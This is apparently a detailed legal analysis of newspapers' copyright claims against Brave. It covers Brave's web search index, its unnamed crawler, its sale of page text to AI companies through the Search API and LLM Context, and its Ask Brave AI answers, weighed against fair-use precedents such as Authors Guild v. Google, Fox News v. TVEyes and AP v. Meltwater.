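Even if Brave had lost to News Corp, some findings would not have carried over to the newspapers' case, because the disputes differ. News Corp's claim over API output mainly concerned text that Brave sold before March 2025. The newspapers are also suing over Ask Brave, which Brave launched in September 2025.

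As things stand, there are no findings to carry over. In *Arizona v. California* (2000), the Supreme Court said that a settlement ordinarily does not decide an issue for later cases, because no court has ruled on it. The dismissal therefore shows neither that Brave lost nor that News Corp's claims were weak. Brave has also lost the chance of a favorable opinion from Tigar, which might have persuaded a New York judge.

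The settlement also weakens Brave's case for moving the New York suits to California, because no judge there is still hearing evidence about its search index.

The newspapers can still use Brave's statements in the California case. A company's factual claims in one lawsuit can usually serve as evidence against it in another, although the company may try to explain them. For example, Brave said in its 2025 complaint that its search results never provide the full text of a web page. The Times will surely compare that claim with its own test, in which the API returned almost a whole article.

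Brave has more freedom to change its legal arguments. Courts sometimes stop a party from reversing its position, but the Supreme Court said in *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001) that they usually do so only when the party succeeded with the earlier one. Brave won no ruling in California, so it could defend itself differently in New York.

The newspapers will probably ask to see the settlement agreement. If Brave agreed to pay for News Corp's articles, the newspapers could argue that a market for licensing articles exists and that Brave is depriving them of income from it. Brave would point to Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which restricts using settlements as evidence of whether a disputed claim is valid or how much it is worth. It could also say that it paid to end a lawsuit, so the price is weak evidence of what the articles would fetch on the open market.

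## Copying pages to build a search index

The newspapers' claim of direct infringement begins with Brave's index. Copying a whole article without permission infringes copyright unless an exception applies, so Brave needs a defense for every protected news page it has stored. In the California case, Brave argued fair use. No report shows Brave making that argument in New York yet, but it almost certainly will, because it can't run a search engine if it loses on this point.

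Brave's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment* (2025) sets the argument out at length. In short:

1. A search engine cannot exist without copying web pages into an index.
2. Brave copies articles so that people can find them, which is a different purpose from publishing them.
3. News articles are largely factual, which favors fair use.
4. People who search see a link, a title and a short extract, never the full page.
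5. The links send readers to the publisher's own site, where the publisher can show them ads or sell them a subscription.

Brave concluded that all four fair use factors favored it. It has a strong case for the index alone, mostly because of two Second Circuit decisions that a trial judge in New York must follow.

### Google Books and HathiTrust

*Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) concerned a group of university libraries that had let Google scan their books and had pooled the scans in a shared digital library of more than ten million works. Anyone could search the full text, but for a book still in copyright, the results normally gave only the pages where the search term appeared and the number of times it appeared on each. The Second Circuit held that this was fair use and highly transformative, since a list of page numbers can't replace reading the book. The court accepted that the libraries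 had to copy every book in full to offer full-text search. It also refused to count lost license fees for search as market harm, because only copies that substitute for the original could cause that kind of harm.

*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) was harder because Google showed searchers some of the text. Google scanned more than twenty million books, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc*. Google did not ask any author for permission. A search returned up to three snippets from a book, each about an eighth of a page.

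The Second Circuit again found fair use. Judge Pierre Leval wrote the opinion, and the Association of Research Libraries notes that he had coined the phrase "transformative use" in a 1990 law review article. He reasoned that a snippet helps a searcher judge whether a book is worth getting, which a count of search terms alone often can't do. Google's profit motive did not outweigh that benefit. Leval also rejected the authors' claim to license fees for search, because copyright doesn't give authors an exclusive right to supply information about their books. The newspapers would get the same answer if they asked Brave to pay merely for listing their articles.

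But Leval said the case tested the boundaries of fair use, and he relied on the limits Google had built in:

- Repeating a search for the same word always produced the same snippets.
- Google permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one whole page in every ten.
- It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a single snippet might be all the reader wanted.
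- Authors could opt out of snippets, as Midpage's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc* also records.
- Google kept the scans on computers walled off from the public internet.

Researchers working for the authors' lawyers ran searches for weeks and never recovered as much as 16% of any book. Leval said the authors would have had a strong claim if Google had made the digitized books themselves available to the public.

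### How well the argument fits news

Brave's claim that it has to copy whole pages is the safest part of its case, since the Second Circuit has accepted that argument twice. News Corp alleged that Brave goes further and stores full copies of articles so that it can return whatever extract it chooses. Storage alone probably doesn't hurt Brave much, and who can access the stored text matters more. Google also kept its full scans, and Brave needs the stored text because it selects each snippet to suit the query.

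The argument from factual writing is much weaker. Leval gave it almost no weight in the Google case, although the authors' books were factual. He wrote that reporters produce factual works too, but nobody could seriously argue that others may therefore "freely copy and re-disseminate news reports".

Brave told the California court that a snippet has at most 300 characters and on average contains less than 1% of the source. Ordinary users get one snippet per website. These extracts are short, but the 1% figure is too low for a typical news story. For a 300-character snippet to be 1% of a page, the page must have 30,000 characters, or around 5,000 words. The Times story that the newspaper used to test Brave's API had 1,295 words, according to Rijo. At six characters per word, including spaces, a full-length snippet would be about 4% of that story.

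Four percent is still small, and well below what the researchers extracted from Google Books, but two differences could matter. Brave's snippets change with the query, so a persistent searcher could collect different pieces of the same article, and Brave's complaint doesn't describe any blocked passages like Google's. Fifty words of news can also include the whole opening sentence, which reporters write to convey the story's main point. Judge Cote gave weight to this in *Associated Press v. Meltwater*, the 2013 decision against a news-monitoring service.

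The newspapers can't object just because a snippet answers a question. Leval gave the example of a student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio and finds the year, 1921, in a snippet. The author may lose a sale, but copyright doesn't protect the date. If a reader learns a baseball score from a Brave snippet and never visits the Chicago Tribune, the paper likewise loses nothing that copyright protects.

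Brave's remaining claim, that it sends readers to publishers, depends on evidence it has not made public. In the 2025 complaint, Brave said its search engine benefits News Corp's companies "by driving internet traffic to their websites", but it gave no traffic figures. The service in *Meltwater* also supplied links, but its customers clicked on them less than once in a thousand times, and Cote rejected the comparison with a search engine. Brave's ordinary search users probably click far more often than that. If so, Brave should be able to show this from the newspapers' visitor records, at least for visits where the browser reports which site the reader came from.

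### Image search in the Ninth Circuit

Brave can also cite two cases about pictures. They do not bind a New York judge, but the Second Circuit has treated them as persuasive.

In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), a search engine copied a photographer's images from the web, shrank them to thumbnails and deleted the full-size copies from its server. The Ninth Circuit held that the thumbnails were fair use because they helped people locate pictures and were too small to enjoy as photographs. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the court reached the same result for Google's thumbnails, even though Google earned advertising money from some of the sites involved and the owner of the photographs had licensed small versions for cell phones.

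These cases help Brave defend the purpose of its index, but they are of little use in deciding how much text it may display. Unlike a thumbnail, which loses detail, a copied sentence is as readable as the original.

The facts of *Perfect 10* also resemble the newspapers' complaint about subscriber articles. The company Perfect 10 sold access to its photographs through a password-protected site that Google did not crawl. Google copied the photographs from other websites, which had posted them without permission.

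### One copy, two uses

The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* complicates the defense because Brave uses its index for more than search. In 1984, *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 to let an artist use her portrait of the musician Prince as a reference for one illustration. The artist, Andy Warhol, made a series of images from the portrait. After Prince died in 2016, Condé Nast paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to license another image from the series for a magazine cover. Goldsmith received nothing and said the license infringed her copyright.

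The Court considered only the purpose and character of the use, and only for that license. Goldsmith also licensed photographs of Prince to magazines, so the foundation's use had much the same purpose as hers, and it was commercial. The Court held that this factor favored her. It expressed no view on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the series or whether a museum could display it, so those uses could still be lawful.

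*Warhol* doesn't overturn the search cases. The Second Circuit still treated the Google Books decision as good law in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), where it ruled against an online library that lent complete scanned books. But Brave needs a justification for both uses of the text, so it can't defend selling the text to AI companies just by showing that it first copied it for search.

The Second Circuit had already separated uses in this way in *HathiTrust*, which involved three uses of the same scans. It approved search as a transformative use. It also approved giving full copies to people with disabilities that prevent them from reading print, though it did not consider that use transformative. It declined to rule on keeping the scans to replace lost books because it was not clear that the authors in the case had standing to object.

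The legal status of the copy in the index remains uncertain if search is fair use and resale is not. Brave could argue that it made one copy for a lawful purpose and that any infringement happened later, when it delivered the text to a customer. The newspapers could answer that Brave has made its copies for both search and resale since it began selling API access in 2023. News Corp divided its counterclaims along the same line.

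The newspapers can find some support in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). Researchers at the oil company had photocopied journal articles, and the Second Circuit found that they did so mainly to build personal files and avoid buying more subscriptions. It ruled against Texaco even though a researcher might later use a copy in the laboratory. A judge who took the same approach to Brave would ask whether it built the index mainly for search or for API sales.

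Whether copying pages to build the index is lawful could greatly change the damages. If the copying infringes, every registered work in the index counts toward damages. If it is lawful, the newspapers have to show which articles Brave delivered to customers or users, and they may be able to prove only a fraction of the more than 12 million works and articles they list in their complaints.

Brave probably has the stronger argument for pages it actually uses in search. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the Second Circuit ruled against a service that let clients watch recorded television clips, but it did not rule on the service's searchable database, which Fox had not challenged. Brave's position is weaker if it stores anything solely for AI customers. It told the California court that it supplies "alternate snippets for AI" that search users never see. If Brave keeps extra text only to produce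 those snippets, it can't call that text a search copy.

### The competition argument

Brave warned that a ruling against indexing would leave web search to Google and Microsoft. The warning has some basis, because most of the apparent alternatives lack a full index of their own. Brave cited Judge Amit Mehta's 2024 antitrust ruling against Google as evidence that DuckDuckGo and Yahoo get their results from Microsoft's Bing. Brave said its own technology took more than ten years to build.

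Competition isn't one of the four fair use factors, but a judge can take it into account. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court said courts weighing market harm should also consider the public benefits of the copying. A third independent search engine is a public benefit, and Brave's argument would carry weight if the newspapers sought to ban indexing altogether.

Brave also argued that Congress had recognized the value of search engines in 1998, when it gave them a "safe harbor" from copyright claims. But that provision, 17 U.S.C. § 512(d), protects a search engine when it links users to infringing material on another site, provided it meets conditions such as removing links after a proper complaint. It doesn't protect the engine's own copying of pages into an index.

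### A crawler without a name

When a browser or crawler requests a page, it sends a line of text called a user agent that identifies the type of software. Google says its crawler identifies itself as Googlebot and that site owners can address it by that name in robots.txt, whereas Brave's crawler has no name of its own.

On its help page, Brave says this is deliberate, because it "must avoid discrimination from websites that allow only Google to crawl them". It also says its crawler skips any page that Googlebot isn't allowed to crawl. Josep Pujol, Brave's head of search, gave a more practical reason in 2023, saying the company lacked the resources to contact every site owner who blocks every crawler except Google's.

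In *Is Bravebot Masquerading as Googlebot?*, a post on Brave's user forum, koihic.miyaji asked whether Brave's crawler was posing as Google's. Pujol replied that Brave uses "standard end-user user-agents" and none that belongs to another company, so the crawler looks like an ordinary person's browser. If that is accurate, Brave isn't impersonating Google, but the answer would also explain why publishers have trouble spotting the crawler. Adding "Bravebot" to robots.txt is unlikely to help. Botcrawl's directory entry *Bravebot* lists that name as one seen in web traffic, but warns against treating it as proof that a visit came from Brave.

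A newspaper that wants to stay in Google and leave Brave therefore has poor options:

| What the newspaper does | Effect on Brave | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bars Googlebot in robots.txt | Brave says it will stop crawling | The newspaper also shuts out Google's crawler |
| Adds a general "noindex" tag to its pages | Brave says it will delist each page after fetching it again | Other search engines that obey the tag also drop the page |
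| Tries to detect and block the crawler | Uncertain, since it looks like a browser | The newspaper may block real readers |
| Asks Brave to stop | Depends on Brave | None, if Brave agrees |

Novaknown describes a newspaper's choice as allowing both Googlebot and Brave's crawler or neither. Blocking Googlebot may not remove the pages Brave has already copied from its index. Brave says it does not treat robots.txt as an instruction to remove a page, and it must fetch a page again to see a noindex tag. A newspaper that blocks crawlers could therefore prevent Brave from seeing the tag that would delist its pages.

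By the Times's account, asking did not work, though Brave may have dropped News Corp's sites soon after getting a letter.

Brave's explanation has some merit, because a site that admits only Google puts every new search engine at a disadvantage, and a search engine without major newspapers isn't much use for news. But by following Googlebot's permissions, Brave treats a newspaper's decision about Google as a decision about Brave. The Times may well accept Googlebot because Google sends it many readers, but that doesn't mean it would accept a much smaller search engine that also sells page text.

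Hiding the crawler does not by itself defeat fair use. In *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004), the Second Circuit said judges should consider whether a copier obtained a work improperly, but it still held that critics who had quoted from a confidential training manual would probably win on fair use. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court doubted that bad faith should matter at all.

The secrecy weakens another possible defense. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a Nevada trial court found that an author had given Google implied permission to show stored copies of his web pages, because he knew of a tag that would have prevented it and chose not to use it. Brave could try the same argument in New York. The newspapers would reply that they never had a way to refuse Brave alone, so their silence was not consent.

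Publishers can't leave Brave's index without leaving Google's, which also weakens Brave's claim that they benefit from being indexed. Staying would be good evidence of a benefit if they could leave Brave's index separately, but since they can't, their presence there shows only that they want to be in Google.

### How paywalled articles could get into the index

In its 2025 complaint, Brave said that it "never accesses or indexes" content that a provider places behind a paywall. The New York plaintiffs say that Brave's AI answers reproduced paywalled articles. One side may be wrong, but Brave could also have collected a subscriber article in several ways without logging in or breaking through any technical barrier.

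With some paywalls, the newspaper's server sends the full article to every visitor, and a script in the page then covers the text unless the visitor has a subscription. A crawler that doesn't run the script can read the whole article. Brave could argue that the newspaper had sent the text to everyone, and the newspaper could respond that a human visitor without a subscription would have seen a paywall. Other newspapers allow a few free articles a month and count them with a small file stored in the reader's browser. A crawler that discards the file looks like a new reader on every visit.

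Novaknown says instead that Brave reaches subscriber articles the same way Google does. Many newspapers give search crawlers the full text of these articles so that the articles will appear in search results. Novaknown's explanation is hard to reconcile with Pujol's account. A site that opens its articles to Googlebot would normally check for Googlebot's name, and often for Google's network addresses too. Brave's crawler presents itself as an ordinary browser, so such a site should show it the paywall.

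Brave might also have found the article somewhere else. Newspapers license stories to other sites, and people repost them without permission, as they did with the photographs in *Perfect 10*. An article may have been free when Brave copied it and gone behind the paywall later.

In one paragraph of the complaint, Brave denied indexing anything a provider places "behind a paywall". In another, it denied indexing what a provider places "only behind a paywall". The second denial would still be true if Brave indexed a subscriber article that was also free on another site. Both statements date from March 2025, so they do not cover what Brave has done since.

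The newspapers could also ask whether Brave obtains articles through its own browser. Brave says its crawler gets some of its information from users who have joined its Web Discovery Project, a data-sharing program that is off by default. Some of those users presumably subscribe to newspapers, and if a subscriber's browser sent Brave the text of a page, Brave could obtain an article that its crawler never fetched. Nothing public shows that this has happened. Brave describes the program as privacy-preserving and publishes its code, so an expert could check what the browser sends.

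The length of an extract can sometimes suggest whether it came from a preview, the opening of a story that newspapers often show non-subscribers. News Corp alleged that Brave's API returned about 120 words from a Wall Street Journal article, which could have come from a preview. The Times got back 1,291 of the 1,295 words of its test story, which is far too much for a preview.

If Brave did index subscriber articles, the index would not necessarily be unlawful. The books in the Google case were not free online either, but the libraries that supplied them owned their copies, and Brave would have to explain how it got its own. A judge might be less forgiving if Brave had evaded a working paywall than if a newspaper's server had sent it the text. Indexing subscriber articles would also mean that Brave had made an inaccurate statement to a federal court, and the newspapers would use that to attack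 its other claims about how the index works.

Brave's and the newspapers' records could settle most of this. For each disputed article, Brave's index should show the web address Brave copied and possibly when. The newspaper's records should show which visitors requested the page at that time and what its server sent them. An expert could then rebuild the page and check whether it contained the full text. To match the two sets of records, the newspapers would need the network addresses of Brave's crawler. News Corp asked for those in its February 2025 letter, and Brave responded by suing. The New York judge could order Brave to hand over the addresses, probably on condition that the newspapers use them only for the lawsuit and not to block the crawler.

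## Selling search results to AI companies

Supplying text from its index to other companies is harder for Brave to defend than the index itself. Through the Search API, Brave charges AI companies for passages from the pages it has copied, which the newspapers call selling their articles. Brave answered the same accusation from News Corp in the complaint Brave filed in California in 2025, and from a journalist in 2023. No report shows Brave making those arguments in New York yet, but they are the obvious ones for its lawyers to try first.

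### How the product grew

When Brave launched the API in May 2023, it sold ordinary search results starting at $3 per 1,000 queries, with 2,000 free queries a month. In the announcement, Brave recommended the service to AI developers in particular, partly for its "exhaustive coverage of recent events", much of which presumably comes from news publishers.

AI developers could pay more to get more text. Neowin's *Brave Search API is now open for use by companies and developers* lists a "Pro AI" plan at $9 per 1,000 queries, with "extra alternate snippets for AI". Two other plans, at $26 and $45, included storage rights. On a help page, Brave told customers to choose a "Data for AI" plan to feed results to a model while it answered questions, and a storage-rights plan to keep the results or train models on them.

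According to Neowin's list, the $9 and $45 plans had the same search features and speed limit, but the $45 plan also included permission to store the results and train AI models on them.

In August 2025, Brave added AI Grounding, which returns a finished answer instead of search results. When Brave announced it, the company listed "train foundation models" among the API's uses. The older AI plans stayed on sale at $5 and $9, according to Search Engine Journal.

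Brave made its biggest change on February 12, 2026, when it launched LLM (large language model) Context, which sends longer passages of page text. The date comes from PPC Land's *Brave's $5 search API wins AI answer test as Perplexity finishes last* (2026). Brave also reduced its main public plans to two, Search and Answers (Brave, 2026).

| Date | Product | Price per 1,000 searches | What the customer receives |
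|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cheapest paid plan | $3 | Search results |
| 2023 | Pro AI | $9 | Results with extra snippets |
| 2023 | Base+ and Pro+ | $26 and $45 | The same kind of snippets, with storage rights |
| August 2025 | AI Grounding | $4, plus $5 per million tokens | A finished answer |
| February 2026 | Search plan, including LLM Context | $5 | Search results or longer passages |

A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word.

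Brave did not mention storage rights when it announced the 2026 plans. According to an answer in Brave's listing on Amazon's AWS Marketplace, a "Data for AI" plan includes storage rights, but the answer looks automated. The newspapers will want the contracts, because their allegation about AI training depends on what customers were allowed to keep.

### Who buys it

In its 2025 complaint, Brave Software named Cohere, Mistral, Perplexity and You.com as customers. The Information reports that Brave has powered search for Meta. Brave executive JP Schmetz told MediaPost that the data company Snowflake was also a customer. In March 2025, Anthropic added Brave Search to its list of subprocessors, outside companies that process data for it. In *Anthropic Trust Center* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison reported that he then asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to search for pelican facts, and its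 ten cited results matched Brave's. The Times's suit also names xAI as a customer, according to *New York Times sues Brave over alleged content scraping* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

In a post about the API's growth in February 2026, Brave (2026) reported "billions of weekly API calls" and said it supplied most of the ten leading language models with live search data. Schmetz gave a lower figure of several billion queries a month.

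At Brave's list price of $5 per 1,000 calls, two billion calls a week would bring in about $520 million a year, but the whole company's annualized revenue was around $100 million in early 2025. API use has grown since then, and large customers probably also pay much less than the list price. A court working out Brave's profits would need to know what those customers pay.

### A chatbot in a search user's place

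Brave told the California court that the API lets a chatbot "step into the shoes" of someone using its search engine. Brave argued that if it may show search results to a person, it may show them to software acting for that person.

This argument is reasonable for links and short snippets. When someone asks a chatbot to look something up, the chatbot runs a search that Brave could lawfully have answered for that person directly. It would be odd if the same snippet became infringing because a program read it first.

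But by Brave's own account, a chatbot may get up to five snippets per website, while a person sees one. Chatbots also read far more pages than people do. When Brave tested AI Grounding's multi-search mode on a set of factual questions, the system ran an average of seven searches and analyzed 210 pages per question, in 74 seconds.

The newspaper also loses a possible visit. A person who wants the rest of a story has to click through to the newspaper's site, which can show an ad or ask for a subscription. A chatbot could follow the link too, and the newspaper could then block it or charge for access. Brave promotes LLM Context as a way to avoid that visit. According to *Service APIs*, Brave's developer documentation, the product gives a model what it needs "without need for further scraping."

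Brave next argued that Google and Microsoft supply their chatbots with results from their own search engines, and that smaller AI companies, which have no search engine, could not compete without access to Brave's. Helping them compete is a real public benefit, and a judge can consider it. The benefit would count for more if all of Brave's customers were small, but they include Meta, which can afford to pay publishers.

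Brave also can't show that its conduct is lawful by pointing to Google, which might be infringing too. Google mostly uses its index in its own products, whereas Brave sells text from its index to other companies. Brave presents this as an advantage, telling customers that Google and Bing "do not make their search engines broadly available to other businesses". In its complaint, it cited a 2023 news report that Microsoft had ordered rival chatbot makers to stop using Bing's data. Google also offers publishers a robots.txt setting, Google-Extended, that keeps their pages out of answers in its Gemini app without removing them from Google's search results. Brave appears to have no equivalent for its API, based on its public help pages.

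Brave's criticism of other companies could also hurt its defense. Its growth post warned AI developers against "scrapers", companies that copy Google's search results and resell them, and described Google's lawsuit against one of them, SerpApi, as partly about "undermining the rights of content creators". Brave's LLM Context announcement added that scrapers violate websites' terms of service. Three months later, in May 2026, Brave argued in court that News Corp's terms did not bind it. Brave can answer that SerpApi takes the results of Google's work, while Brave does its own crawling and ranking. But if a newspaper's article appears in both companies' results, the same text has been taken from the newspaper in both cases.

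### Rights to the output

The phrase "storage rights" drew criticism soon after the API launched. Analytics India Magazine reported concern about the copyright status of the text that Brave was selling with "rights to use data for AI inference". In July 2023, the journalist Alex Ivanovs asked Josep Pujol, Brave's head of search, about this. News Corp quotes Pujol as replying that Brave was selling rights to "the output of the API request" and "not rights to content, copyrighted or not". Brave also said at the time that its use of page content was "a standard and expected feature of all search engines", according to Novaknown.

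One sensible reading is that Brave's terms of service can forbid customers to store what they receive, and that a customer who pays more is released from that restriction. On this reading, Brave never claimed to own or license the articles. The help page is consistent with this, since it says customers may store the data "as long as you have rights to do so".

Brave may also own a copyright in its selection and ranking of results. But under 17 U.S.C. § 103(b), copyright in a compilation covers only what the compiler added, so it would give Brave no right to the sentences in those results.

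Pujol's distinction could help Brave against a charge that it sold fake licenses. It does little against a charge of direct infringement, because a company can infringe by copying and distributing an article without claiming to own it. The distinction also creates a problem for customers, because if Brave passes on no rights to the articles, a customer that stores them for training needs its own permission or legal defense.

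### How long is a snippet?

Brave and News Corp gave the California court different accounts of how much text the API returned. Brave said it sent up to five snippets per website, each with a maximum of 300 characters. At six characters per word, that is about 250 words in total. News Corp alleged that each "Extra-alternate Snippet" ran from about 150 to 260 words before March 2025 and that Brave sent up to five per result. That would total as many as 1,300 words, enough for most news stories.

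The two sides may have meant different things by "snippet". Five of Brave's snippets total 250 words, and News Corp's longest single snippet is 260 words. If News Corp treated a bundle of five snippets as one and then multiplied by five, it counted the same text five times.

News Corp's own examples suggest that something like this happened. It reported about 215 words from a New York Post article, 140 from one in Barron's and 120 from one in the Wall Street Journal. All three are under Brave's 250-word ceiling and far below 1,300. News Corp also alleged that the API had reproduced an entire New York Post article with minimal changes, but a very short article could fit within 250 words.

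Even if Brave's count is right, five snippets can be a large part of a news story, since 250 words is 19% of a 1,295-word story and half of a 500-word one.

### The Times's test

The Times used the story in that calculation for its test. Rijo reports that Brave's API returned 1,291 of the story's 1,295 words, or 99.7%.

Under the limits Brave described in 2025, one response could not have contained that much text. It would have needed about 26 snippets of 300 characters, and Brave said it sent five. If News Corp's higher figure for characters per snippet was correct, five snippets could just about have held the story. Otherwise, the Times must have combined several responses or used a different product, most likely LLM Context.

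LLM Context has a much higher limit. By default, it can return up to 4,096 tokens from one page, and a customer can raise this to 8,192. The whole Times story would take about 1,700 tokens.

| Version of the API | Most text from one page, in words |
|---|---|
| Brave's account, March 2025 | about 250 |
| News Corp's account of the period before March 2025 | about 1,300 |
| LLM Context, default setting | about 3,000 |
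| LLM Context, highest setting | about 6,100 |

Brave's 2025 description does not fit what it sells now, though it may have been accurate when Brave filed it, eleven months before LLM Context launched. In its current documentation, Brave contrasts the "titles and short snippets" of traditional search with the "actual page content" that LLM Context provides. Customers could once receive as many as 100 snippets from one page, according to *AI Search*, a Brave reference page for programmers. Brave has since removed that setting and now limits responses only by tokens.

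Brave had claimed that search results never give users a page's full text. It probably repeated the claim in its second complaint, in May 2026, since News Corp's answer to that complaint quotes part of the same sentence. LLM Context had been on sale for three months when Brave filed the second complaint. Brave could say it meant the results people see on its search page, and the statement may well be true in that sense.

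How much the test proves depends on how the Times ran it. If the Times asked an ordinary question about the news and left the settings alone, Brave sold nearly a whole article to a customer who had not asked for it, and other customers are probably getting whole articles too. The result would prove less if the Times searched for the story's exact headline and turned off the filter that removes less relevant passages. With the filter off, the API will "return all extracted content", according to Brave's documentation.

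Brave can point out that LLM Context answers queries and does not fetch a page whose address the customer supplies. This safeguard is modest because a customer can limit a search to a single website, so someone who knows a headline could search for it on the Times's site alone.

Brave could also argue that sending the Times its own article at its own request harmed nobody. Courts have not been very receptive to this argument. In *Olan Mills v. Linn Photo* (1994), the federal appeals court in St. Louis held that a photo shop had infringed by making copies for an investigator whom the copyright owner had hired. Brave would do better to produce records showing how much text its customers usually receive. If the typical response contains two paragraphs from each of a dozen sites, the Times's result will look like an exception.

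Those records would also help the newspapers. LLM Context can show when Brave last fetched a page, which could help establish when the copying happened. Brave says that LLM Context breaks pages into passages "in real time" and usually adds less than 130 milliseconds to a search. Fetching many pages from the web that quickly would be difficult, so Brave probably works from stored copies, as News Corp alleged.

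### Two earlier services that sold the news

In New York, the newspapers can rely on two decisions about companies that searched the news for paying clients. Brave's API resembles both services.

*Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) binds the trial judge. TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and made a searchable database from their captions. For $500 a month, a client could search for a word, watch clips of up to ten minutes containing it, and save or email them.

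The Second Circuit accepted that the clips were somewhat transformative, since they let clients find a few relevant minutes in a huge volume of broadcasts, but it still ruled for Fox. News segments are short, so a ten-minute clip would usually contain everything the client wanted. TVEyes was also keeping money that Fox could have earned by licensing its broadcasts for such a service.

The TVEyes decision is a serious problem for Brave's argument that publishers sell nothing comparable. Fox didn't run a service that monitored 1,400 channels, just as no newspaper can search 40 billion pages for a chatbot. The court still reasoned that TVEyes's success proved clients would pay for access to the clips, and that Fox was entitled to a share of that market. It made no difference to the court that TVEyes had asked Fox for a license and failed to get one.

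Brave can try to distinguish Fox News v. TVEyes on the ground that TVEyes's clients watched Fox's clips as broadcast, whereas an AI company's model uses passages from several sources to generate a new answer. Brave might argue that if the answer is transformative, supplying the passages for it should be too.

The Second Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Infinity Broadcast v. Kirkwood* (1998). Wayne Kirkwood ran a service that let subscribers listen by telephone to radio stations in distant cities. Subscribers used it for purposes such as checking that advertisements had aired or scouting for presenters, not for entertainment. The court considered Kirkwood's own use rather than his subscribers', and said he was simply retransmitting the broadcasts. Brave does more than Kirkwood did, because it selects and ranks passages, but it still delivers the newspapers' sentences.

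*Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013) is closer on its facts because it concerned written news. Meltwater's software crawled news websites and sent subscribers reports of articles that matched their keywords. For each article, a report typically gave the headline, a link, up to 300 characters from the opening, and about 140 characters around the keyword. Judge Cote ruled that this was not fair use, because Meltwater worked as a clipping service, giving clients the news itself instead of helping them find it.

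Meltwater's two extracts came to around 440 characters, while the five snippets Brave described in 2025 could contain 1,500. Brave therefore can't assume its older, shorter product is safe.

But *Meltwater* is a weaker precedent than *TVEyes*. It is a trial court decision, so another judge in the district need not follow it, and the parties settled before the Second Circuit could review it. The decision also came two years before that court approved Google's book snippets. And Cote relied on Meltwater's practice of sending clients the opening of every article, which was often the best part. Brave picks passages to suit the query, so it may often leave out the opening.

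Brave could use these differences to defend the API's ordinary search results, which have links and single short snippets, even if it loses over LLM Context. It could then keep selling search to AI companies, but those companies would have to visit the newspapers' sites for the rest of the text or pay for it.

### Whether lost license fees count

The newspapers say Brave undercuts them in a market where AI companies already pay for journalism. Novaknown cites reports that Amazon pays the Times $20 million to $25 million a year, and that OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp more than $250 million over five years. News Corp's filing also lists its own deal with Meta; OpenAI's deals with Condé Nast, Axel Springer and the Financial Times; Reuters' deal with Meta; and the Associated Press's deal with Google.

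Brave told the California court that publishers license articles for training models, which is different from helping a chatbot answer a question. Several licensing deals cover uses other than training. Reuters agreed to supply news for answers by Meta's chatbot, and the Associated Press agreed to send Google a live feed for Gemini. Amazon's agreement with the Times covers summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa as well as training.

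Brave is also much cheaper. At its list price, $20 million buys four billion searches, and each can return text from up to 20 pages under the default settings. An AI company could receive nearly all of a Times story, along with text from other sites, for half a cent.

That does not prove that the newspapers have lost any deals because of Brave. Meta has used Brave's search and also pays News Corp. Mistral, a Brave customer, agreed in 2025 to pay the news agency Agence France-Presse for stories to use in its chatbot. Brave could argue that its customers still buy licenses when they want reliable access to a publisher's work. The newspapers would say that these deals prove a market for licenses exists, and that other customers have used Brave to avoid buying them.

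Brave's more basic objection is that counting lost license fees as harm is circular. A publisher loses a fee only if the user needed a license, and a fair use doesn't need one. If courts counted every unpaid fee as harm, the copyright owner would always win on this factor.

The Second Circuit dealt with this problem in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, its 1994 decision about photocopied journal articles. It counted lost fees only in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed." Publishers had already set up a system for selling photocopying licenses, so those fees counted. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, partly because he thought the reasoning was still circular. He later wrote the *TVEyes* opinion, in which the court counted Fox's lost fees.

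The court has also limited when lost license fees count as market harm, which helps Brave. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher had reproduced small images of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead. The court found this transformative and refused to count the lost fees, even though the publisher had paid other owners for images. It reasoned that a copyright owner can't take over a market for transformative uses just by selling licenses in it. Two federal judges in California applied similar reasoning to AI training in 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*.

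Those rulings help Brave only if selling the text is transformative enough. When Brave sells a link and a sentence or two, it has a good chance of persuading a judge that the use meets that test, and the license deals would then matter little. When the API delivers 99.7% of an article to a company that could have licensed it, *TVEyes* is the closer precedent, and the newspapers can probably count the lost license fees as market harm.

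## Answers written by Brave's own AI

Brave has to defend Ask Brave's answers itself, because no customer writes them. In both California complaints, Brave asked for a ruling that its AI summaries were fair use. It filed the first complaint six months before it launched Ask Brave, when it offered only shorter summaries. No report shows Brave making the fair use argument in New York yet, but it will need some version of it there.

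### From two sentences to a full answer

Brave's first AI answers came from the Summarizer, launched in March 2023. They were generally two or three sentences long with at least one citation, according to Search Engine Land's *Brave Search adds AI Summarizer feature*. For example, when a user searched for the number of days until Christmas, the Summarizer gave the number and converted it to weeks, hours and months.

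TechRadar's *Brave Summarizer takes on Bing and ChatGPT* reports that the Summarizer ran on three of Brave's own language models, adapted from the older models BART and DeBERTa. DeBERTa is suited to finding and classifying passages and BART to rewriting them, so Brave probably used DeBERTa to pick out sentences and BART to reword them.

Brave later changed the feature's name, first to Answer with AI and then to AI Answers, according to PPC Land's *Brave launches Ask Brave combining search and AI chat in single interface*. It also added a chat mode for follow-up questions. When it launched Ask Brave, Brave said that AI Answers gives "quick summaries" while Ask Brave "provides longer answers".

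Ask Brave uses retrieval-augmented generation, which involves copying at several points:

| Step | What Brave's software does | What happens to the article's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Finds pages in the index that match the question | The index already holds a copy |
| Extraction | Picks out relevant passages | Brave copies them word for word |
| Prompting | Gives the passages and the question to a language model | The model receives the original wording |
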